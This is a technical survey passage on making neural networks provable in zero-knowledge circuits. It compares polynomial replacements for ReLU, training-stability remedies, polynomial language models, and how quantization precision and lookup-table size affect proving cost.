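Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021) tried the first way with low-degree polynomials in *Sisyphus*. Their simplest replacement was the Taylor series of ReLU, which reduces to x/2. A network with this activation is linear however many layers it has, and none of their networks that used it reached 27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

They then fitted polynomials to ReLU over an interval from −a to a, using a search program to choose the degree (2 to 9) and the interval for each network. The accuracy of a five-layer digit classifier fell from 99.32% to 99.14%. On CIFAR-10, VGG16's accuracy fell from 92.78% to 13.31%, mostly because values inside the network became too large for floating-point numbers. On the images where that didn't happen, its accuracy was 87.57%.

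Garimella and colleagues conclude that swapping fails for most deeper networks, but in their results ResNet32's accuracy fell only from 91.72% to 90.48% without any retraining. The shallower ResNet18 fell from 93.21% to 13.64%. Depth evidently isn't the only factor, but a designer can't count on a given network keeping its accuracy.

### Why x² + x works better than x²

A finite field has no fractions, so polynomials with integer coefficients are the natural choice for a proof. In *On Polynomial Approximations for Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable ReLU Networks*, Ali, So and Avestimehr (2020) asked whether such polynomials can approximate ReLU uniformly, meaning that for any tolerance, some polynomial stays within that tolerance of ReLU over the whole interval. They cannot, even between −1 and 1, although polynomials with real coefficients can approximate every continuous function on a bounded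 interval this way.

No polynomial with integer coefficients approximates ReLU on [−1, 1] with a smaller maximum error than the zero function. Such a polynomial's values at 1 and −1 differ by twice the sum of its odd-power coefficients, which is an even number. ReLU's values at those points are 1 and 0, which differ by 1, so the polynomial can't match both. Since its values there are integers, it must be off by at least 1 at one of them. The zero function is never off by more than 1 on this interval.

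Polynomials with integer coefficients can uniformly approximate twice ReLU on [−1, 1], although they can't approximate ReLU itself. Ali and colleagues use a known theorem that a continuous function on this interval can be approximated this way exactly when its values at −1, 0 and 1 are integers and its values at −1 and 1 are both even or both odd. Twice ReLU meets these conditions because its values at the three points are 0, 0 and 2. The factor of 2 does no harm because the next layer's weights can absorb it.

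The simplest polynomial through these three points is x² + x. It's a rough fit, off by 1/4 at x = ±1/2, and the theorem guarantees closer fits only for higher degrees. But x² is much worse, off by 1 at both ends of the interval.

For intervals of length 4 or more, integer polynomials can't uniformly approximate anything except themselves. Ali and colleagues therefore start from the best quadratic with real coefficients on the interval from −a to a, which is x²/2a + x/2 + a/16. Multiplying by 2a and dropping the constant gives x² + ax. (The theorem is less of a barrier than it sounds, since a circuit can use fractional coefficients if it scales them up to integers and accepts longer numbers.)

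Adding x to x² requires no extra multiplication, because x² + x = x(x + 1). In R1CS, x² + x takes one constraint, the same as x².

Ali and colleagues compared the activations in two convolutional networks, one with seven activation layers and the other, Network in Network, with nine. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Network and dataset | ReLU | x² + x | x² |
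|---|---|---|---|
| 7 activation layers, CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 83.0% | 77.4% |
| 7 activation layers, CIFAR-100 | 54.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 88.7% | 81.0% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 64.2% | 55.4% | 46.0% |

Networks using x² + x were 4.0 to 9.4 points more accurate than those using x². They came close to ReLU networks or slightly beat them in three of the four tests, and fell 8.8 points short in the fourth. The comparison with ReLU is less controlled because the ReLU networks also kept max-pooling and ran on real numbers, while the polynomial networks used sum-pooling and ran in a finite field.

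The accuracy gap between the two polynomials is odd, because x² + x is just a shifted square, (x + 1/2)² − 1/4. Each layer of a network normally adds a constant, called a bias, to its weighted sums. The bias in the layer before the activation can supply the 1/2, and the bias in the layer after it can absorb the −1/4. Apart from effects at the edges of the image, networks with either activation can therefore compute the same functions, so the difference in accuracy must come mostly from training.

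The slope at zero is a likely cause. Training changes a weight in proportion to the slope of the activations it feeds. For small inputs, the slope of x² is 2x, which is close to 0, while the slope of x² + x is 2x + 1, which is close to 1. If this is right, a designer could train with x² + x and then rewrite the network with plain squares for a prover such as SafetyNets that supports no other activation.

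### What polynomial networks can represent

Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken proved in 1993 that networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region if, and essentially only if, the activation is not a polynomial. If the activation squares its input, for example, the network's output is a polynomial of degree at most 2, however many neurons the layer has. The closest such polynomial to x³ between −1 and 1 is 3x/4, which is off by as much as 1/4. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Composition Activations*, cite an older result of this kind as a reason not to use pure polynomials in language models.

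The limit applies to networks of fixed depth. A second layer of squares raises the degree to 4, and L layers raise it to 2ᴸ, while the number of weights grows only in proportion to L. A network can use squares to multiply any two values, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. With products and sums, a deep enough network can build any polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Kidger and Lyons (2020) proved that this approximation is possible even if the layers have limited width.

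Polynomial networks need depth to be expressive, but in a proof, depth makes the numbers too large for the field. The theorems also cover only a bounded region of inputs and don't guarantee that training will find the right weights, and both limitations cause problems in practice.

### Escaping activations

*Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (Diaa, Fenaux et al., 2023) replaces ReLU with the polynomial 0.314 + 0.5x + 0.156x² − 0.00293x⁴, fitted between −5 and 5. The polynomial approximates ReLU well in that interval, where an input of 5 gives about 4.9, but not far outside it. An input of 10 gives −8.4, and an input of 20 gives −396. If −396 were passed unchanged to the next activation, the output would be about −72 million.

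Garimella and colleagues call this the escaping activation problem. It can ruin a finished network's answers, as it did with VGG16, but it does more damage during training. Training updates the early weights using a gradient that is passed backwards through the network and multiplied by the slope of each activation on the way. ReLU's slope is always 0 or 1, but the slope of x² at an input of 10 is 20, so five such layers multiply the gradient by 3.2 million. The weights then change far too much, which pushes the next values even further out of range.

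Diaa and colleagues recorded such a collapse in a small network on CIFAR-10, where the weights became undefined within about three epochs (passes through the training data). Three training steps before that, some inputs had already left the interval, but the outputs still resembled ReLU's. One step later, a single value in the first layer went too far outside the interval, and the last activation produced about −2,000. The resulting gradient destroyed the weights. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because the gradients explode before the penalty for wrong answers can pull the values back.

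### How to keep training stable

The most direct remedy is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit but keeps its direction. Ghodsi and colleagues needed it even for SafetyNets. But clipping only limits how far the weights move in one step, so the values inside the network can still drift out of range. Al Hossain and Rahman (2025), in *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks*, found that clipping alone often failed, especially with activations of degree 4 or 8.

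A range penalty counters the drift itself by adding a term to the training loss that grows when an activation's input leaves the interval. Diaa and colleagues use (x/4.8)¹⁰ by default, which is about 0.001 at half the limit, 1 at the limit of 4.8, and 1,024 at twice the limit. Al Hossain and Rahman use an exponential penalty that is zero inside the limit, reaches 147 when the input is 5 beyond it, and exceeds 22,000 at 10 beyond.

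Such steep penalties can themselves produce enormous gradients. Diaa and colleagues therefore phase in their penalty over the first four epochs and clip out-of-range inputs during training. They remove this clipping after training, when the network should no longer need it. Al Hossain and Rahman combine their penalty with gradient clipping. In their tests, networks trained much more reliably with both than with either alone, though some runs still diverged.

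Inputs keep falling outside the interval if it is too narrow, but widening it too much makes the polynomial fit ReLU badly near zero, where most inputs lie. Al Hossain and Rahman recommend limits of 10 to 14 for degree 2, 20 to 30 for degree 4 and 35 for degree 8.

A penalty also doesn't guarantee anything about inputs unlike the training data. Field overflow carries the same risk, but an escaping activation can make the answer wrong even when every number fits in the field.

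Normalization rescales the values before they reach the activation. Batch normalization, the most common kind in image classifiers, subtracts the average of the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. After training, it uses fixed averages, so it becomes a multiplication and an addition with known constants. Chielle and colleagues show how to merge it into the activation so that the circuit has no separate normalization step. If the normalization is b₁x + b₀ and the activation is c₂x² + c₁x + c₀, combining them gives another quadratic with leading coefficient b₁²c₂.

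When Al Hossain and Rahman clipped the gradients of the batch normalization parameters along with the others, training often failed even with polynomial activations of degree 2 and always failed with degree 8. They now exclude those parameters from clipping.

Garimella and colleagues tried a different normalization, based on the smallest and largest values in each layer. Training became stable for every network they tested, but activations escaped again afterwards, when the network used stored estimates of the two extremes. With the true extremes, the values stayed under control. Finding those takes comparisons, though, and comparisons are what the polynomial was supposed to avoid. (They named their paper after Sisyphus because each promising fix brought them back to the start.)

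The last remedy is distillation, in which the polynomial network learns to imitate a ReLU network. Garimella and colleagues copy the first layer of a trained ReLU network, replace its activation with x², and train the copy until its outputs resemble the original's. They then freeze that layer, add the second layer, and repeat. Finally, they gradually unfreeze the layers and train the network on the real task.

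This worked for up to 11 layers, but accuracy fell considerably. VGG11 reached 82.19% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.46% with ReLU, and 52.08% on CIFAR-100, compared with 68.36%. VGG16 and both ResNets diverged because small errors in the early layers grew in the later ones. Adding the min–max normalization let these networks finish training, but ResNet32 scored only 56.93% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.48% when Garimella and colleagues simply swapped in a fitted polynomial.

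Three of these groups tested ResNet18, which makes their methods easier to compare. Figures in brackets are for the same group's ReLU network.

| Method | Degree | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella and colleagues: imitation and min–max normalization | 2 | 83.6% (93.2%) | 65.2% (74.4%) |
| Diaa and colleagues: range penalty, temporary cut-off, batch normalization | 4 | 93.4% (94.7%) | 74.9% (76.6%) |
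| Al Hossain and Rahman: range penalty, clipping, batch normalization | 2 | 89% (91%) | 63% (64%) |
| Al Hossain and Rahman: the same | 8 | 91% (91%) | 66% (64%) |

Range penalties work better than imitation. The ReLU network in the last two rows is weak and so easier to match, and those rows look best because their polynomials match or nearly match it. On CIFAR-100, that ReLU network scores about 12 points less than the one Diaa and colleagues trained, and 11 points less than their polynomial network.

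Chielle and colleagues also trained ResNets with degree-2 polynomial activations and report accuracy comparable to ReLU. They recover some of the lost accuracy by combining the outputs of several models, which fit into unused space in their encrypted data. A proof has no such unused space, so each extra model would add to the proving work.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a much harder test, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Diaa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with their fourth-degree polynomial to 77.7% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for a ReLU version. Part of that gap may come from differences in training, because they trained the polynomial network from scratch but used a pretrained ReLU network from the PyTorch library. A higher-degree polynomial reached 79.2%, but it was too large for the 64-bit arithmetic of their encrypted system.

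Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, gave up on imitating ReLU. Their PolyNeXt networks compute two different weighted sums of the same inputs and multiply them. In matrix form, a layer is

W₀((W₁x) ∗ (W₂x)),

where ∗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Such layers are called bilinear, and a square is the special case in which W₁ and W₂ are equal. Each product takes one multiplication of two unknowns, just like a square, but the layer has an additional weight matrix, which matters in R1CS if the weights are hidden.

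The largest convolution-only PolyNeXt model reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for ConvFormer, an ordinary network of the same size and similar structure. The largest model with attention tied with its counterpart, CAFormer, at 85.2%. Putting a standard activation back into the smallest models lowered their accuracy by 0.1 to 1 point. Wang and colleagues suggest that each factor in a product helps train the other, and that a standard activation blocks this whenever its slope is close to zero. But they designed the network around products, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that polynomials are better in general.

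Products of large values cause the same instability as squares, and some PolyNeXt models have nearly 200 layers. Wang and colleagues control this instability by multiplying each block's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1 before adding it to the block's input. The factors start smaller in deeper layers. After training, they are constants, so they can be merged into the weights. When Wang and colleagues instead used a common alternative whose factors start at 1, accuracy fell by 12.8 points.

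These models have no activation functions, but they are not pure polynomials because they keep layer normalization, which computes a new average and standard deviation for every input and so needs a division and a square root. The models with attention also divide the attention weights by their sum. To remove these operations, Wang and colleagues trained versions with a form of batch normalization and, in the attention model, a stored estimate of the sum.

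| PolyNeXt model | With layer normalization | Fully polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 million parameters, convolutions | 80.2% | 78.3% |
| 6.5 million parameters, with attention | 80.9% | 78.0% |
| 26 million parameters, convolutions | 83.9% | 82.7% |

The 82.7% is the strongest result here for a network made only of additions and multiplications, and it is 0.3 points below a ConvFormer of similar size. Wang and colleagues report a 5-point improvement over the best earlier fully polynomial network, but the improvement is 3.5 points over the 79.2% that Diaa and colleagues had already reached. The results include no fully polynomial versions of the larger models, so it's unclear whether the gap keeps shrinking with size.

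Wang and colleagues designed their networks for encrypted inference and did not build proofs. The networks' accuracy shows that polynomials can replace the usual activations in a strong classifier, but it doesn't show that proving such a classifier would take much less work. Networks this deep would still have to rescale many times in a proof.

### Language models

A transformer, the usual design for language models, has three kinds of non-polynomial steps: the activation between the weight matrices of each feed-forward layer; softmax, which uses exponentials and a division to turn attention scores into weights that add up to 1; and normalization, usually in every layer. Several projects with "polynomial" in their titles replace only the activation, or only part of it.

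Zhuo and colleagues compared several activations in models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens. The best, PolyNorm, divides x, x² and x³ each by its norm across the layer, then adds them up with learned coefficients. It averaged 58.68% on six language tests, compared with 57.47% for SwiGLU, a popular activation, and 57.18% for ReLU. The divisions keep the powers from growing too large, but each one requires a square root. Another version, PolyReLU, adds up powers of ReLU, so a proof would need everything that ReLU needs, plus two multiplications.

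Hu (2026), in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, replaced the smooth functions SiLU, sigmoid and tanh with polynomials of degree 3 and 4 to speed up training on graphics processors. After nearly 100 billion tokens, the training loss differed from that with the original functions by +0.079, +0.003, −0.107 and +0.003 in four settings, where a negative number means the polynomial did better. Each setting had only one pair of runs, so the small differences could easily be noise. The +0.079, for SiLU in an ordinary feed-forward layer, is about twice the 0.04 gap between ReLU and PolyNorm in the tests by Zhuo and colleagues, though the models and data were different.

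These polynomials would save little in a proof because Hu's method still needs comparisons. It cuts off inputs beyond a limit, then fits only the positive half of each function and uses the input's sign to restore the other half. A prover would have to check both the cutoff and the sign with digits or lookups, as it does for ReLU.

Fully polynomial language models exist, but they are small by current standards. *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) reports that conversion raised perplexity from 18.98 to 19.89 in a 6-layer model and from 16.89 to 18.91 in a 12-layer model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

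*PowerSoftmax* (Zimerman, Adir and colleagues, 2024) produced a polynomial model with 1.4 billion parameters. It replaces the exponential in softmax with an even power, making each attention weight xᵖ divided by the sum of all the xᵖ. The model trains with this division, layer normalization and an ordinary activation still in place. A second round of training adds a range penalty to narrow the inputs to these operations. Polynomials that are accurate over the narrower ranges then replace them.

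The polynomial models were made from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 61.7% for the largest original model to 60.2% for its polynomial version on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and from 72.0% to 71.0% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The largest loss was on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Accuracy there fell from 56.8% to 48.7% with five examples in the prompt.

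The polynomial models also had extra training, which may hide some of the accuracy loss. The smallest one, with 70 million parameters, beat its original on most tests, in one case by 12 points, and the change of activation is unlikely to explain that. Zimerman and colleagues say they haven't fully evaluated how well the models generate longer text.

| Model | Result, with the ordinary model in brackets | Non-polynomial steps that remain |
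|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Diaa and colleagues | 77.7% on ImageNet (80.8%) | none |
| PolyNeXt, 26 million parameters, Wang and colleagues | 82.7% on ImageNet (83.0%) | none |
| PolyNeXt with attention, 57 million parameters, Wang and colleagues | 85.2% on ImageNet (85.2%) | layer normalization, division in attention |
| PolyNorm, 1.3 billion parameters, Zhuo and colleagues | 58.7% on six language tests (57.5%) | normalization inside and outside the activation, softmax |
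| SiLU replacement in ordinary feed-forward layers, Hu | training loss higher by 0.079 | sign tests and cut-offs, softmax, normalization |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters, Zimerman and colleagues | 60.2% on ARC-Easy (61.7%) | none after conversion |

A proof may not need the last stage of these conversions, in which polynomials replace the remaining normalization and activations. In *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, most of the increase in perplexity came at that stage: 0.74 of the 0.91 points in the smaller model and 1.76 of the 2.02 in the larger one. Encrypted computation requires this stage because it supports only addition and multiplication, but a prover can handle divisions and square roots with helper values, as it does for rescaling. A designer could avoid most of the loss by keeping the divisions and square roots and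 using lookups for the activations.

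## Do fewer bits per number make a proof cheaper?

Proofs use integer arithmetic, so a developer must first round the network's numbers to a chosen number of bits. Using fewer bits makes a network smaller and faster on ordinary hardware but often makes little difference to a proof. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) varied the precision of three GPT-2 models between 8 and 16 bits, and the proving time changed by less than 5%. Large changes occur mainly at a few thresholds, where a number stops fitting into one field element or a lookup table becomes too long.

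### Rounding after training and during it

Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a trained model. If the largest magnitude in a list of values is *a*, signed *b*-bit quantization typically uses the scale *s* = *a*/(2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1), divides every value by *s* and rounds to the nearest integer. With 8 bits and a largest value of 2.54, the scale is 0.02. The value 0.333 then becomes 17, which stands for 0.34. The method needs no further training, only a few sample inputs to measure how large the activations get ("activations" here means the values that pass from layer to layer).

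Quantization-aware training simulates rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. The computer stores every weight at full precision but rounds it whenever it runs the network, so the loss includes the error caused by rounding. Training needs the gradient of this loss with respect to the stored weights. However, a rounding function is flat between its jumps and has no slope at them, so the exact gradient would be zero and the weights would never change. The usual solution is the straight-through gradient, which treats the slope of the rounding as 1 in the backward pass and applies the rounded weight's gradient to the stored weight.

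Suppose a network has a single weight, stored as 0.34, and the scale is 0.25. The input is 2, the correct output is 1, and the loss is the squared error.

1. In the forward pass, 0.34/0.25 = 1.36 rounds to 1, so the network uses a weight of 0.25. Its output is 0.5, and the loss is 0.25.
2. In the backward pass, the gradient for the rounded weight is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −2. The straight-through rule assigns the same gradient to the stored weight.
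3. With a learning rate of 0.01, the stored weight rises by 0.02 to 0.36.

The rounded weight is still 0.25, because 0.36/0.25 = 1.44, which rounds to 1. The next update has the same gradient and raises the stored weight to 0.38. Since 0.38/0.25 = 1.52 rounds to 2, the network uses a weight of 0.5, and the output is correct. If the computer had stored only the rounded weight, each update would have moved it from 0.25 to 0.27 and rounding would have moved it back.

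After quantization-aware training, the developer discards the full-precision weights and keeps the integers. An 8-bit network trained this way has the same circuit as one rounded to 8 bits after ordinary training, so the proof takes the same work. Quantization-aware training can reduce that work only indirectly, by keeping the network accurate at a precision where proofs take less work.

### What a proof demands of the rounding

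Ordinary quantization software can compute a new scale for every input. A circuit can't easily do this, because its constants and lookup tables must be fixed before the input arrives. Yoon and colleagues therefore run eight passages of Wikipedia text through each model, record the largest activation at each point in the network, and use the resulting scales for all later inputs.

Fixed scales can reduce accuracy considerably. With 12-bit weights and activations, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 17.30 on C4, a collection of web pages. With a new scale for every token, its perplexity was 9.13, close to the unrounded model's 9.12. Per-token scales helped in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. A circuit could handle these scales too, but it would have to find the largest activation for every token, which takes many comparisons.

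The circuit must also check the rescaling. If the inputs have scale *sₓ*, the weights *s_w* and the outputs *s_y*, the circuit has to multiply each sum by *sₓs_w*/*s_y*, which is rarely a convenient number. If it is 0.0061, for example, the designer can approximate it by 25/4,096. For a sum of 10,000, the circuit multiplies by 25 to get 250,000, and the usual division by 4,096 gives 61 with remainder 144.

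If all scales are powers of two, the circuit can skip the multiplication by 25 and only divide. But a scale may then be almost twice as large as necessary, which wastes up to one bit. Yoon and colleagues found that these choices hardly matter at 16 bits, where perplexity stayed within about 1.2% of the original in every test. At 12 bits, power-of-two scales raised the perplexity of the small model TinyLlama on C4 from 15.32 to 16.90.

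Finally, every sum has to stay within the field's range. A proof system works in one fixed field, so the developer can't switch to a wider integer type when a sum gets too large, as they could on an ordinary chip.

### ZEN, an early quantizer for R1CS

Boyuan Feng and colleagues built ZEN in 2021 to fit quantization to a proof system. ZEN is a compiler that turns floating-point image classifiers into 8-bit networks and then into R1CS constraints (Feng, 2022, *System for Efficient Big Data Analytics*). It keeps the weights hidden, so every product of a weight and an input needs a constraint.

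Two of ZEN's techniques remove bit splits from the circuit. Common 8-bit formats store a value as a non-negative integer *q*, from which the software subtracts an offset *z*. The difference can be negative, and finding its sign would take a bit split. "Sign-bit grouping" avoids this by expanding a sum of products (*q* − *z*)(*q′* − *z′*) and adding up the terms with plus signs separately from those with minus signs, so the circuit never handles a negative number. "Remainder-based verification" checks divisions with a helper remainder, as in ordinary rescaling. Feng reports that ZEN's quantization reduced constraints by up to 73.9 times for convolutions and 8.4 times for fully connected layers, without losing accuracy compared with standard quantization.

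An 8-bit number leaves most of a 254-bit field element empty, so ZEN's third technique, stranded encoding, packs several numbers into one element and computes several products with one multiplication. In decimal, for example, we can pack 3 and 5 as 5,003, and 2 and 7 as 7,002. Their product is 35,031,006, which contains 3 × 2 = 6 in the last three digits, 5 × 7 = 35 at the front, and an unneeded 31 in the middle.

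Separating packed numbers requires a bit split, and doing this after every multiplication would cancel the benefit of packing. The circuit can instead add the packed products first and split only the total. If the next pair of elements is 1,004 and 2,006, their product is 2,014,024, and adding it to the previous product gives 37,045,030. The last three digits contain 3 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 30, and the leading digits contain 5 × 7 + 1 × 2 = 37, so the circuit has computed both sums with two multiplications instead of four. According to Feng, this reduced constraints by up to another 2.2 times for convolutions and 3.4 times for fully connected layers.

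Lower precision lets more sums fit into one field element. A sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers takes about 25 bits, allowing for the by-products, so a 254-bit element has room for ten such sums. With 16-bit numbers, each sum takes about 41 bits and only six fit.

Overall, ZEN needed 5.4 to 22.2 times fewer constraints than a straightforward circuit for the same networks, and 15.35 times fewer on average. These figures exclude the constraints that tie the network to its commitment. The circuit has to hash all the hidden weights, and ZEN doesn't reduce the number of constraints this hashing needs. The table adds these constraints to both versions.

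| Network | Straightforward circuit | ZEN | Commitment | Saving without commitment | Saving with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowNet, handwritten digits | 0.36 million | 0.07 million | 1.69 million | 5.4× | 1.2× |
| Small LeNet, CIFAR | 16.8 million | 0.77 million | 1.28 million | 21.8× | 8.8× |
| Large LeNet, faces | 611 million | 55 million | 107 million | 11.1× | 4.4× |

For the digit classifier, the commitment takes up almost the whole circuit and ZEN saves very little. Generating a proof for one image with the large face classifier still took about four hours, and the setup data filled almost 50 gigabytes.

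### How many bits language models need

Yoon and colleagues tested nine language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They simulated the rounding because running a prover for every model and precision would have taken far too long. Their software rounds each group of values to integers, converts them back to floating-point numbers and continues with ordinary arithmetic. It does the same for the nonlinear functions, which it replaces with lookup tables. A few steps, such as computing attention scores, remain in floating point.

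The simulation is accurate enough for the large effects reported, but not for very small ones. On nine matrix products from GPT-2 Small, it differed from true integer arithmetic by less than one part in a million when run with 32-bit numbers. With BF16, the 16-bit floating-point format in which the models were loaded for the main tests, it differed by about 0.2%, which is more than the 0.07% error from 16-bit integer rounding itself.

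Low precision did much less harm in weights than in activations. Perplexity rose by at most about 20% with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, but in most models it was more than 10 times the original with 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Most models needed 12- or 14-bit activations to come close to their original perplexity, and sensitivity didn't consistently rise or fall with model size.

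Unusually large activations are a likely cause. If one activation reaches 1,000, an 8-bit scale has steps of about 7.9, so values smaller than about 3.9 in magnitude round to zero. With 12 bits, the steps are about 0.49. The improvement from giving each token its own scale fits this explanation, because an extreme value in one token then doesn't affect the scale of the others.

A rounded model can have acceptable perplexity and still behave differently from the original. Yoon and colleagues compared the five most likely next tokens in the rounded and unrounded models. On Wikipedia text, the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B shared 96% of these tokens when weights and activations were rounded to 16 bits, but only 65% at 12 bits. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 96% and 86%. An auditor who wants a proof about token probabilities would therefore have reason to prefer 16 bits, even where 12 bits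 look sufficient on an ordinary benchmark.

### The table that ruined the large models

The lookup tables for nonlinear functions raised perplexity more than the rounding of weights and activations did. In this study, a *B*-bit table has 2ᴮ entries, spaced evenly over the range of inputs seen in calibration, and each input is matched to the nearest entry. The following table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, divided by the perplexity of the same model with 16-bit weights and activations and exact nonlinear functions.

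| Model | 8-bit tables | 12-bit tables | 16-bit tables | 16-bit tables, 24-bit for normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,866 | 1.01 | 1.00 | not needed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | over 10,000 | 126 | 1.00 | not needed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | over 10,000 | 1,248 | 1,127 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | over 10,000 | 5,255 | 1,497 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 32.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | over 10,000 | 148 | 131 | 1.00 |

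Sixteen bits were enough for the GPT-2 models, which earlier zkML papers had often used for testing, but severely degraded four larger models. Yoon and colleagues replaced one function at a time and traced the problem to RMSNorm, which divides a token's activations by the square root of their mean square. Its lookup table stores 1/√*x*, where *x* is the mean square.

At one point in Qwen2.5-7B, *x* ranged from 0 to 65,461. A table of 65,536 entries therefore had steps of almost 1, and 66% of the inputs used the entry for zero. Losing detail does the most harm near zero, because 1/√*x* is steepest there. The correct results for 0.04 and 0.4 are 5 and 1.58, but both inputs get the same entry. A 24-bit table has steps of 0.0039 and gives 5.06 and 1.58 for those two inputs. With that table, none of the sampled inputs used the entry for zero.

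In three of the four models, the RMSNorm table alone caused almost all the damage. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it raised perplexity by only 4% on its own, but by a factor of 131 when combined with the other tables. Using a 24-bit RMSNorm table repaired all four models, even with every other table still at 16 bits.

A longer table may not be the best fix, though. RMSNorm needs just one lookup per token each time it runs. Qwen2.5-14B runs it twice in each of its 48 blocks and once at the end, so it makes 97 of these lookups per token, in a table with 16.8 million entries. The prover could instead supply the result as a helper value *r*, and the circuit could check by multiplication that *r*²*x* is as close to the required constant as rounding allows. This would take a few multiplications and range checks for each lookup it replaces, perhaps with long numbers, but no table for the function. Yoon and colleagues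 didn't test this option or measure how long a proof with the 24-bit RMSNorm table would take.

### What precision costs in practice

Moving from floating-point numbers to integers saves far more proving time than moving from 16-bit integers to 8-bit ones. The circuit has to check the exponents, normalization and rounding in every floating-point operation. Yoon and colleagues estimate that proving the seven matrix products in one block of Qwen2.5-14B for a single token would take 33.9 hours in floating point. With 16-bit integers, the same products took 95 seconds in DeepProve, a prover for language models, which is about 1,280 times faster. All 48 blocks would take about 67 days in floating point and 76 minutes with 16-bit integers.

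However, the floating-point time is an extrapolation. Yoon and colleagues proved only eight output columns of each product and scaled the time up to the full width of as many as 13,824 columns. On the eight columns alone, integers were only 17 to 31 times faster. The gap widens with size because DeepProve took only 11 times as long to prove 640 times as many columns. Scaling the floating-point time in proportion is reasonable, since that circuit works through operations one by one. But the two times come from different proof systems, and the number format accounts for only part of the difference.

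Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the number format. It proves the result of a test that averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens to judge whether the text was in a model's training data. They wrote the test as two programs for SP1, a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs. One uses floating-point numbers, and the other uses integers and a table of logarithms. For 4,096 tokens, the integer version needed 19 times fewer processor steps and took 33 seconds to prove, while the floating-point version took 91 seconds. For 64 tokens, both took about 25 seconds because SP1 has a large fixed overhead.

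Precision made almost no difference among integer formats. Yoon and colleagues proved GPT-2 on 16 tokens and varied the precision of either the weights or the activations, keeping the other at 16 bits. Times are in seconds.

| Model | 16-bit weights and activations | 8-bit weights | 12-bit weights | 8-bit activations | 12-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 104.5 | 102.7 | 104.1 | 106.3 | 105.5 |
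| GPT-2 Medium | 222.4 | 221.2 | 217.2 | 228.3 | 225.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 525.6 | 524.6 | 527.3 | 545.6 | 543.2 |

Proofs with 8-bit activations took 2–4% longer. Text length had a much larger effect, with an increase from 4 tokens to 32 raising the time for GPT-2 Small from 73 to 126 seconds. These tests didn't include a model with both weights and activations at 8 bits, but since neither change saved much alone, a large saving from combining them would be surprising.

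They changed the sizes of the lookup tables for GeLU, the activation in GPT-2, and for the exponential in softmax. These are again proving times for GPT-2 Small, in seconds.

| Table size | Only GeLU changed | Only exponential changed | Both changed | Part of the proof for the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 103.6 | 104.7 | 104.8 | 0.5 |
| 12 bits | 103.4 | 104.5 | 103.3 | 0.6 |
| 16 bits | 102.7 | 102.7 | 102.7 | 1.3 |
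| 24 bits | 248.4 | 120.5 | 265.5 | 103.8 |

Reducing both tables from 16 bits to 8 made them 256 times shorter but saved no time, while increasing them to 24 bits made the proof 2.6 times slower. The increase added 146 seconds for GeLU but only 18 for the exponential, so these timings don't reliably predict how much time a 24-bit RMSNorm table would add.

### Why the cost moves in steps

In a sum-check prover, the work for a matrix product depends on how many field elements the matrices contain. A field element takes up the same space whether it holds an 8-bit or a 16-bit number, and multiplying two elements takes the same time. As long as all the sums fit in the field, precision has no effect on this part of the proof.

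Proving work jumps when a sum no longer fits in the prover's field. Many newer provers use a 31-bit field called BabyBear, with p = 2,013,265,921, which can represent signed numbers up to about 1.007 billion. Most matrix products in Qwen2.5-14B add up 5,120 terms. With 8-bit weights and 11-bit activations, the largest possible sum is 5,120 × 127 × 1,023, or about 665 million, which fits. With 12-bit activations it is 1.33 billion, which doesn't. One product in each block adds up 13,824 terms, so with 8-bit weights its activations can have at most 10 bits.

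Above the limit, the prover has to split each number into parts, called limbs, and store each limb in its own field element. If both factors have two limbs, one multiplication becomes four, and the circuit also has to check the carries between limbs. Going from 10-bit to 12-bit activations could therefore add a lot of work in this field, while going from 12 to 14 might add little, because the numbers already have two limbs. In a larger field, such as the one in the GPT-2 tests, none of these precisions reaches the limit.

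Lookup tables cause a different kind of jump, because a long table can take more work to prove than the lookups. GPT-2 Small made 823,000 lookups for GeLU and the exponential, whatever the table size. A 16-bit table has 65,536 entries, so shortening it barely changes the total work. A 24-bit table has 16.8 million entries, about 20 times the number of lookups, and accounts for most of the proving work. The jump therefore comes somewhere between 16 and 24 bits, but Yoon and colleagues took no measurements between those sizes.

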